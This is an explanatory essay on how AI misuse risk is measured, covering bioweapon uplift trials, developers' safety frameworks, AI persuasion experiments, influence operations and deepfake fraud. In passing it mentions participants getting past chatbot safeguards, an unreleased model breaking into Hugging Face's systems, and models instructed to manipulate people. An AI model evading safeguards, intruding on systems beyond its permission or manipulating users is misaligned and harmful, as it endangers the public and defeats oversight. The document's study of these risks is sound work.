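AdvBench and similar tests measure whether a chatbot answers a dangerous question, not whether the answer would help anyone do harm. OpenAI's testers had only roughly compared GPT-4 with search engines. In January 2024 researchers began to publish controlled trials comparing people who could use a language model with people who could not. Scientists had already worried for some years that AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and an early cause of the worry was a drug-discovery program, not a language model.

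### A drug-discovery program and a classroom

Fabio Urbina and his colleagues at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals use a program called MegaSyn to propose molecules that might make good drugs. It normally uses toxicity data to avoid dangerous side effects. For a security conference in 2021, they had it search instead for toxic molecules similar to a known nerve agent. The program ran overnight on a 2015 Mac and proposed 40,000 substances in less than six hours, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. These included known chemical weapons and many new molecules that might be toxic.

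Urbina and colleagues published a short account in March 2022. King's College London, one co-author's university, described it in *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) as a "wake-up call" for drug-discovery companies. But the 40,000 substances were predictions, and the team made none of them. A longer list of agents would also be little help to an attacker who cannot make the existing ones. In April, Chris von Csefalvay's *A different shade of grey* (2022) called the worry unreasonable because the world already had enough chemical warfare agents.

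Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguished language models, which might teach people who know little, from specialized design tools, which might let experts do something worse than before. He thought it an open question whether the chatbots of 2023 taught dangerous subjects better than a search engine did. But a chatbot can combine many sources, adapt its explanation to a beginner, and mention things the user did not know to ask about. Sandbrink's example was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons. One suggested reason is that its chief scientist did not appreciate the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces. He would have learned this from a search engine only if he had thought to look it up.

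Also in June 2023, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described a classroom exercise at MIT. Students without scientific training had an hour to test whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four possible pathogens, explained how to make them, listed suppliers unlikely to check orders, and suggested hiring a laboratory if the user lacked the skills. The paper concluded that language models would make pathogens capable of causing a pandemic widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them.

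The students had shown that the chatbots would answer their questions. But the exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine, so nobody could say how much the students would have found in an hour without a chatbot. Nobody tried to carry out the advice either.

### Success with and without the model

Uplift is the success rate of people who have the model minus the success rate of people who do not. Suppose 200 volunteers attempt a task, and a random half of them can use a chatbot. If 15 of the 100 with the chatbot succeed and 10 of the 100 without it do, the uplift is 5 percentage points. Chance could easily produce a gap this large, because a few more of the able volunteers may have landed in the chatbot group. The 95% interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about −4 to 14 points. So the chatbot may have made people slightly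 worse at the task or more than doubled their success rate.

Researchers call such a result "not statistically significant", which means that the trial was too small to tell whether the model made a difference. Readers often take it to mean that the model made none. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be about 2 to 8 points, and chance would no longer be a good explanation for the difference.

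Some researchers instead report a ratio, which is 1.5 in this example. A ratio can make a small increase seem large when success is rare. A rise from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 triples the success rate but adds only 0.2 percentage points.

The result also depends on what the comparison group may use. If its members have nothing to consult, any useful source, including a public library, would appear dangerous by the same test. Most researchers therefore give them internet access, so that the trial estimates the model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of the internet.

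### Written attack plans

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describes an exercise in which 12 teams of three researchers played attackers and planned a biological attack in one of four invented scenarios. In every scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others also had a chatbot, either model A or model B. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per person. Specialists in biology and security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

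| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). No plan was good enough to carry out. Teams with the same tools often differed by more than a point, so a trial with 12 teams could have detected only a large effect.

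Mouton and colleagues also ran three extra teams, all with chatbots. Two knew very little about biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last among all 15. The third team was skilled at getting past chatbots' safeguards and wrote the best plan, but the researchers attributed this mainly to its careful reading of published science. The judges also didn't discuss its plan as a group, a step in which they lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

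Model A refused many detailed questions, and its users often went back to Google. The trial therefore tested the model with its safeguards in place and does not show how much the model could have helped someone who had removed them.

OpenAI published a larger trial on 31 January 2024, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) calls this "at most a mild uplift" and says it was not large enough to be conclusive. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons*, the company wanted such tests to serve as a "tripwire", with a high score showing that a model needed closer investigation.

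RAND's researchers concluded that language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought this might overstate the findings of a study that tested only planning. DailyAI reported that Mouton, one of the RAND researchers, told reporters that future models might close the gap in attackers' knowledge.

Experts can compare many written plans without anyone handling anything dangerous, and can judge whether each writer found the right information, put the steps in a sensible order and noticed the obvious obstacles. But they cannot tell from a plan whether its writer could obtain the materials, do the delicate work by hand or notice that a step had failed. A plan can also overstate the writer's ability, since a chatbot can write fluent instructions that the person submitting them does not understand.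 A poor plan written in a few hours can lead experts to underestimate its writer, who might learn a good deal from months of practice with a chatbot.

### Safeguards before proof

Anthropic had promised to act on such evidence before these trials took place. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was an early safety framework, a document in which a developer publishes which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic modelled the policy's levels on laboratory biosafety levels. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, and Anthropic promised not to release such a model without stronger safeguards. Release decisions now depended on this marginal risk, which nobody could reliably measure.

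In 2025 Anthropic had participants write plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some using only the internet and others also using a Claude model. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without a model, and people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high, according to a summary in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's separate laboratory trial had only eight participants. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) criticizes earlier uplift studies for having as few as eight to ten participants.

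Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its level 3 safeguards, which it had not applied to any earlier model. Zhang and colleagues write that the trials of written plans contributed to this decision. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but said it could no longer rule this out. It released Sonnet 4 the same day under the ordinary level 2 safeguards.

The new safeguards supplemented refusal training with separate classifiers, which monitored conversations in real time and blocked a narrow range of material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic also tightened its security against theft of the model, since a thief could run a copy without the classifiers.

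In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can use a computer to carry out tasks. It classified the system as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which its framework requires stronger safeguards. This too was a precaution, as OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Mouton and colleagues found no significant difference and concluded that the models of 2023 added little. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI could not rule out a dangerous difference, so they added safeguards. The invented trial with 200 volunteers is consistent with either response, because its interval includes both no difference and a success rate more than twice as high. The choice depends on whether it is worse to hinder some honest biologists with an unnecessary classifier or to omit a necessary one, which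 could in the worst case contribute to an epidemic.

### Novices in the laboratory

Few researchers had tested whether a model helps people with physical work. In July 2024, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico began studying how well GPT-4o could assist with standard laboratory tasks (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024, *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*). In the largest public trial, the research group Active Site had 153 people with minimal laboratory experience work for eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025.

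Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave participants five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that does not cause disease. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. The developers' safety classifiers were off. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped to fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

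Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The uplift was −1.4 points, well within the range of chance. In one of the central tasks, growing human cells, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). People with models also tended to get further before they failed, and did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that models made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

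The trial had less statistical power than its size suggests because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the central tasks. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results make a very large effect unlikely, at least for novices using mid-2025 models, but do not rule out a moderate one.

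Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching someone. The models often recommended the wrong materials or gave incorrect genetic sequences, errors that a beginner would struggle to notice. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

Zhang and colleagues got a very different result with models of about the same generation. Their 57 novices solved biology problems on computers, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The models often did even better alone, so the novices were not getting all the help available. Some participants alternated between working with and without models in a fixed order, which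 is a weaker design than random assignment. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information.

These findings are compatible, because a model can answer a written problem but cannot supply the manual skill that physical work requires. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) warns against comparing uplift figures from such different kinds of study. It recommends separate measurements of finding information, planning, solving problems, doing the physical work and recovering from failure.

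Gupta and colleagues at Amazon found that good answers do not always produce uplift, even in written plans. They asked 527 non-experts to plan CBRN attacks in invented scenarios. One group had only public tools such as a search engine, another had an unreleased model, and a third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and was at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans.

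The experts judged that the model had given expert-level instruction in 69% of the chemical weapons plans made with its help and 68% of the radiological ones. But only the radiological plans were materially better than those made without the model, a difference that the quality of the instructions alone would not have shown. Amazon trained the model further on the radiological problems and updated its content filters before release. In a repeat test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

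### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

Attackers have consulted chatbots about explosives, which are generally easier to make than biological weapons. On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US Army soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself moments before the explosion, which slightly injured seven other people. Sheriff Kevin McMahill said the following week that Livelsberger had asked ChatGPT about explosives while preparing the attack. McMahill knew of no earlier US case of someone using ChatGPT to help build such a device. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given information already available online and had warned against harmful or illegal activities.

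On 17 May 2025 a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed the bomber, Guy Edward Bartkus, and injured four people. In a criminal complaint the next month, federal investigators said Bartkus had used an AI chat program to look up information about explosives. They accused another man, Daniel Park, of sending Bartkus large quantities of a chemical for the bomb and staying at his house for two weeks while they experimented. Park died in custody the same month, so no court tested these claims.

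In both cases, investigators established that the attacker had asked a chatbot about explosives, but not that he would have failed without it. Livelsberger had years of military training, and Bartkus, according to the complaint, had a human accomplice and a supply of materials. The chatbots may have saved them time or helped them avoid a mistake, but a single attack can't show this because there is no comparison group.

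A model could pass refusal tests and still answer some of Livelsberger's questions, because those questions would be harmless from almost anyone else.

### The marginal-risk objection

OpenAI's reply about Las Vegas was a form of the marginal-risk objection that a model adds little danger if it repeats what an attacker could have found anyway. In 1997, the U.S. Department of Justice had said much the same about bomb manuals and the internet. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, raised the objection about language models and biological weapons in November 2023, according to DailyAI.

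The historical record supports the objection. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which only 36 involved a biological weapon, with a median death toll of zero. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists noted that such attacks are rare and argued that current AI was unlikely to make them more common in the next few years. If attackers have mainly lacked practical skill, equipment and a place to work unnoticed, better information will not help them much.

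Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, answer that people overrate tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to put into words. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry to make a bomb. They also questioned three models from 2024 and judged that all three gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus.

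The Norwegian attacker built his bomb in 2011, long before ChatGPT, which shows that a determined person can acquire difficult skills without a chatbot. The dialogues with the three models show that the guidance existed in text, but not that a novice could follow it. Most of Hong and colleagues' participants could not complete the central tasks even with newer models. But they were hourly workers with four hours a day, and a fanatic might persist for years.

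A stronger reply is that a very small uplift can matter when the possible harm is enormous. If a model raised the success rate of attempted biological attacks from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, the uplift would be only 0.1 percentage points, but the expected number of successful attacks would double. A trial would need more than 20,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. The trials can therefore rule out large effects on ordinary novices, but not a small change that would still matter a great deal.

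The effect also depends on the attacker. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a lone attacker mainly gains information and help with problems, but still lacks expertise and equipment. An organized group can pool skills to turn the same information into something usable. A state may gain less in relative terms because it already knows so much, but its specialists and advanced laboratories could let it do more with a modest improvement. Trials on students and other novices show little about the effect on groups or states.

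### Open models and a moving baseline

By 2026 OpenAI was trying to keep biological help available for defence. Its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* proposes "trusted access" for qualified experts who work on vaccines, detection and similar tasks, along with stronger safeguards as models improve. Trusted access depends on the company running the model on its own computers, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, cannot control who uses it after release.

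Reflection AI, an American company, faced that problem when it released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of 13 open models and well above the 31% benchmark for human experts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) nevertheless rates Beam's biological and chemical risks as "Limited", by which the company means that Beam does not materially add to the threat compared with similar open-weight models.

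The company's evidence included a trial in which 20 people with no scientific education had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The Beam group averaged 0.4 and the Kimi group averaged 6.6, but one Kimi user, who scored 56, accounted for about 85% of that group's total.

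Reflection AI acknowledged that the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant, but still concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift. The trial cannot support that conclusion because it had no comparison group that used only the internet. If both models had helped novices equally, the two groups would still have had similar results.

The choice of baseline is defensible because withholding Beam would not have taken Kimi K3 away from anyone. But if every developer compares its model only with the latest open ones, each release can appear to add little risk while the total keeps growing. OpenAI's reasoning about the largest GPT-2 had the same weakness. A third group with only the internet would have shown how far open models had already moved the baseline. Reflection AI says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

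## Persuasion: a risk that one developer added and then removed

In December 2023 OpenAI put persuasion on its short list of catastrophic risks, alongside biological weapons, and in April 2025 it removed persuasion from the list. Five months later Google DeepMind added a very similar risk to its own list. Over the same period, researchers gathered much better evidence that chatbots can change people's minds.

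Brundage and colleagues had already worried in 2018 about programs that work out what to say to each voter, and OpenAI had held back GPT-2 partly over fears of fake news. By 2023, some people also expected models to become more persuasive than any human. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he expected "superhuman persuasion" well before AI was superhuman at general intelligence, as reported in The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit that November, OpenAI said it would track persuasion along with hacking, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that copy themselves.

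### The scale of 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's first safety framework, covered four risk categories: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI would score each model in each category before and after adding safeguards, and could release only models that scored "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. The levels for persuasion were as follows:

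| Level | How persuasive the model is | What OpenAI expected |
|---|---|---|
| Low | like a low-quality article | negligible effect, since such articles are common |
| Medium | like typical human writing, or a talk with a randomly chosen person | help for biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns and scams |
| High | like a "country-wide change agent" | dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | able to get almost anyone to act against their own interest | a weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

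OpenAI's reasoning was partly about cost, as in the 2018 report. A polished podcast or a long doorstep conversation takes a lot of human work, but a model could produce any content up to its own skill level almost for free. OpenAI compared a "medium" model to a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce. It did not explain how to measure whether a model was a country-wide change agent, and it called all its thresholds speculative.

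OpenAI published its scores in system cards. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) compared the model's political articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers. Overall, the model was no more persuasive than the professionals, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons, and OpenAI rated its text just above the threshold for "medium". OpenAI rated the model's voice "low". In a survey of more than 3,800 people, conversations with the voice model shifted political preferences 65% as much as conversations with a person, and the shift had almost disappeared a week later.

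Later models also scored "medium". OpenAI had its o1 model reply to posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Human raters placed the model's replies at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile of human-written replies. In another test, one model played a con artist and tried to get money from a second model. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of these conversations, according to its February 2025 system card.

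These tests were easy to repeat, but they measured the danger OpenAI had described only indirectly. A rater can find an argument persuasive without changing their own view, and a model playing a victim may be easier or harder to fool than a person. Still, persuasion had by now passed through all three stages: OpenAI had named it, tested for it, and set a score, "high", that would block a release. Persuasion was one level below that, at "medium", the highest score a released model could have.

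### Why OpenAI removed it

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, tracks only three categories of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. To be tracked, a risk has to meet five criteria.

- It is plausible, with an identifiable path from the model to the harm.
- It is measurable by tests of what the model can do.
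- It is severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It is "net new", so nobody could have caused the same harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- It is instantaneous or irremediable.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of persuasion's dangers needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI did not go through the criteria one by one, but severity seems to have mattered most, since the same sentence referred to its definition of severe harm. Propaganda seldom kills thousands of people directly, it already existed in 2021, and it usually works slowly enough for opponents to answer it.

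The severity test cannot fully explain the removal, though. OpenAI's 2023 framework already covered only risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill "many individuals", and it counted persuasion among them. The later version barely changed that threshold, but it added requirements that a risk be new and that it be sudden or impossible to undo.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company would handle persuasion by other means. Its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, forbids using them to manipulate political views. The company restricted political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and it investigated influence operations after the fact. According to the framework, OpenAI would also keep studying how persuasive its models were, but releases no longer depended on the results.

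*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an article in Fortune, collected reactions to the removal of persuasion. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, called it a mistake, given how persuasive the models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, a specialist in AI ethics, said that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children or to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology found it troubling that companies might drop a risk from their rules just as their systems were getting close to posing it.

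Bogen's worry fits the scores, but the scores do not show that OpenAI removed persuasion to avoid a "high" rating. Its models had stayed at "medium" for most of a year, and OpenAI said that none was clearly superhuman on ChangeMyView. An AI safety researcher from another organisation, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, thought the change was reasonable. He said that persuasion was hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a chemical attack. Persuasion is certainly more ambiguous, because it also has good uses. For example, a doctor may want a chatbot that can persuade a patient to take a vaccine.

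The LessWrong post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected on different grounds. In its interpretation, OpenAI considered persuasion "mundane and reversible". The post argued that this might be true of 2025 models but would not stay true, and that a sufficiently persuasive model might also persuade other AI systems. The new framework included "research categories" for risks that did not yet meet its criteria. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons into these categories because it could not study them properly without access to classified information, but it did not move persuasion there, although it could have.

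### Google DeepMind's threshold

On 22 September 2025 Google DeepMind announced that it was adding "harmful manipulation" to its safety framework. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes the new capability threshold, which a model reaches if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, over the course of its interactions with them, making severe, large-scale harm more likely. Google would then have to document why its safeguards were sufficient before releasing the model.

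Google does not define "severe" by a number of deaths or dollars, and it calls the threshold exploratory. Its current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends only moderate security against theft for a model that reaches the threshold, on the grounds that manipulation does its damage relatively slowly and society can defend itself. OpenAI, which requires that a harm be sudden or irremediable, instead treated slowness as a reason to leave a harm out.

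In March 2026 Google published the tests behind the threshold. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. The researchers first recorded each participant's attitude and then assigned participants at random to three groups. One group got information without any AI, another talked to a model set up to steer them, and the third talked to a model explicitly instructed to use manipulative tactics. Afterwards the researchers measured attitudes again and gave participants a choice, such as how to invest in a simulated market or which dietary supplement to prefer.

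*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), the paper on these studies, measures efficacy, or how much a model changes beliefs and behaviour, separately from propensity, or how often it tries manipulative tactics such as playing on fear. A model could score high on one and low on the other. The models used these tactics most when told to. They were least effective on health, and success in one subject did not predict success in another, so a developer who tested only political arguments could not assume that the result held for investments. King also warns that behaviour in a controlled study does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

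Google had used an earlier version of these tests on Gemini 3 Pro. It judged that the model had not reached the threshold and released it in November 2025. No release is known to have been delayed because of the threshold.

### OpenAI's later revisions

Manipulation returned to OpenAI's documents in May 2026 with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. The EU's code of practice for AI developers covers harmful manipulation. The framework describes three levels of danger for hacking, for CBRN weapons and for loss of control over a model, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and repeats that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

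In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and another, Astra, seemed to have reached the "critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) covers monitoring, alignment and security but does not mention persuasion. OpenAI had dissolved its preparedness team in July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 framework in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September.

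### What conversations can change

The anonymous researcher was right that persuasion is awkward to test, but several groups outside the companies had found ways to do it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, so someone who started at 80 on a 100-point scale would end up around 64. The effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

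Goldman and Kahn cite research of this kind as a sign that persuasiveness is not dangerous in itself. That is fair, but the experiment also suggests that people are easier to persuade than many psychologists had thought. The participants changed their minds about beliefs that mattered to them after only a few minutes with the model. With a different instruction, the model could use the same ability to argue people out of true beliefs.

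GPT-4 may be more persuasive when it knows something about the listener. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people each debated either another person or GPT-4 in short online debates. Some opponents received a few facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 raised the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with its side by 81%, compared with a human opponent who did not have them. If GPT-4 and a person were equally persuasive, GPT-4 would win half of the debates in which one of them did better, and odds of 1.81 to 1 correspond to winning about 64%. The 81% is therefore not the increase in the number of people who changed their minds. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 26% to 161%. Without the personal facts, GPT-4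 did not do significantly better than people.

A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that personal information mattered little. It covered three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, usually before and after talking to a model that argued for it. Personalising the arguments increased the models' effect by less than a point on average. Extra training for persuasiveness made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the choice of instructions up to 27%. The most persuasive simple instruction was to pack the conversation with facts and evidence.

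Those facts were often wrong. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use as much information as possible, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. When they combined everything that made a model persuasive, it shifted people's views by about 16 points, and roughly three in ten of its claims were inaccurate. A model that has to produce twenty pieces of evidence in ten minutes may run out of true ones, so these results don't necessarily mean that false claims persuade better. But a campaign that trained a model only to persuade would probably also make it less truthful, even if nobody told it to lie.

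The results on personalisation conflict less than they seem to. Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human debaters, but their groups were small enough that their estimate could be far too high. Hackenburg and colleagues compared personalised with ordinary conversations across hundreds of issues, so their estimate is a better guide to how much a campaign would gain from voters' data. The gain seems to be smaller than people had feared since 2018.

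*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which voters talked to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in their country's election. The experiments took place before the American election of 2024 and the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025. Among 2,306 Americans, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points. The American shifts were probably smaller because voters already had firm opinions of two very famous candidates. In all three countries, the models made more false claims when they argued for the candidate on the right.

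Even 3.9 points is several times the effect researchers had measured for video advertisements in earlier American campaigns. But an advertisement takes 30 seconds and reaches people who did not ask to see it.

### What real operations did

OpenAI's threat reports describe how people have used its models in covert campaigns. The first, from May 2024, described operations that mixed machine-written text with human writing. Ben Nimmo, who led the investigations, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped the operators write more and translate better, but did not solve their main problem, which was getting the text in front of people in a way that seemed credible.

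Evidence from elections later that year supported this. OpenAI banned accounts that had posted comments about the vote in Rwanda and an Iranian operation that had written long articles about the American election. None of the operations went viral, according to Straight Arrow News's summary of OpenAI's report.

The later operations were more elaborate. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably run from China. According to the accompanying *June 2026 Threat Report*, the operators invented American and Chinese-immigrant personas who encouraged an influencer to criticise the United States. They also had ChatGPT tidy up lists of links, polish reports to their superiors, and write code to log in to many social media accounts automatically.

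In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a fake think tank, supposedly based in Israel, with a website full of copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that made Russia look good. It seems to have reached relatively few people.

In the experiments, a model talks with one person and adapts to that person's replies. The operators in these records mostly used ChatGPT to write posts, translate and format text. Their failure to win an audience is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a persuasive model talked to voters one at a time.

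### From a survey to an election

A shift of 3.9 points on a scale of 100 does not mean that 3.9% of voters switch, because someone whose support for a candidate moves from 10 to 14 will still vote for the other one. The participants were also paid for their attention, whereas a voter at home can close the window. Hackenburg and colleagues found that around 40% of the shift remained after a month, and the opposing campaign can use the same tools.

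A chatbot's effect on an election depends heavily on how many voters talk to it. Suppose that candidate A leads candidate B by 510,000 votes to 490,000. B's supporters run a chatbot, and 5% of A's voters, or 25,500 people, have a full conversation with it. If one in 50 of them switches to B, 510 votes move and A's lead shrinks from 20,000 to 18,980. For B to win at that rate, the chatbot would need to talk to about 98% of A's voters.

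In a close race, the same 510 switches could decide the result. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Nobody could detect an effect that small in the election returns or a later survey, so failing to find one does not show that there was none. The same is true of the small trials of biological uplift.

The limited reach of operations so far is weak evidence of safety for other reasons too. As in the days of GPT-3, OpenAI sees only what people do on its own service, and its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that operators increasingly combined several AI models. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT refused when a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for a plan to discredit Japan's prime minister. But the same user had it edit status reports on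 a much wider set of covert operations, which OpenAI judged to be large and well funded. A refusal from one model does not end a campaign of that size and funding. Nimmo himself warned against complacency in 2024, because operations that fail for years can suddenly break through.

Distribution is also a problem only for outsiders, because a company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience that trusts it and comes back every day. If the company's owner, or a government with power over the owner, told the model to favour one party, nobody would need fake accounts or a bogus think tank. The measures OpenAI substituted for its persuasion category would not catch this, because its investigators look for customers who misuse the model, and this instruction would come from the developer. Testing the model's persuasiveness before release would at least show how much such an instruction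 could achieve.

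## Fraud and impersonation

A fraudster can make a fortune by deceiving one person and does not need to reach thousands of people, as a propagandist does to change an election. Two cases in January 2024 made impersonation with AI a public issue, one that cost a company millions of dollars and one that targeted voters. Both used synthetic voices, which a text-only model cannot produce.

### The Arup call and the Biden calls

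A finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, seemingly from the chief financial officer in the UK, about a "confidential transaction". Fortune (2024) reported that the employee was suspicious at first but then joined a video call with fake versions of the officer and several colleagues. According to Dezeen, the employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to five local bank accounts and discovered the fraud only after raising the matter with headquarters.

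Police received a report on 29 January and had arrested nobody by early February. They said the fraudsters had found video and audio of the real people on YouTube and used it to imitate their voices (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). According to the South China Morning Post, police in the city had never before seen a faked video conference in such a scheme.

Two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters received automated calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. The calls appeared to come from the mobile phone of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party who was helping to run a campaign for Biden. Steve Kramer, a political consultant whose client Dean Phillips was running against Biden, admitted devising the scheme. Phillips did not know about it, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

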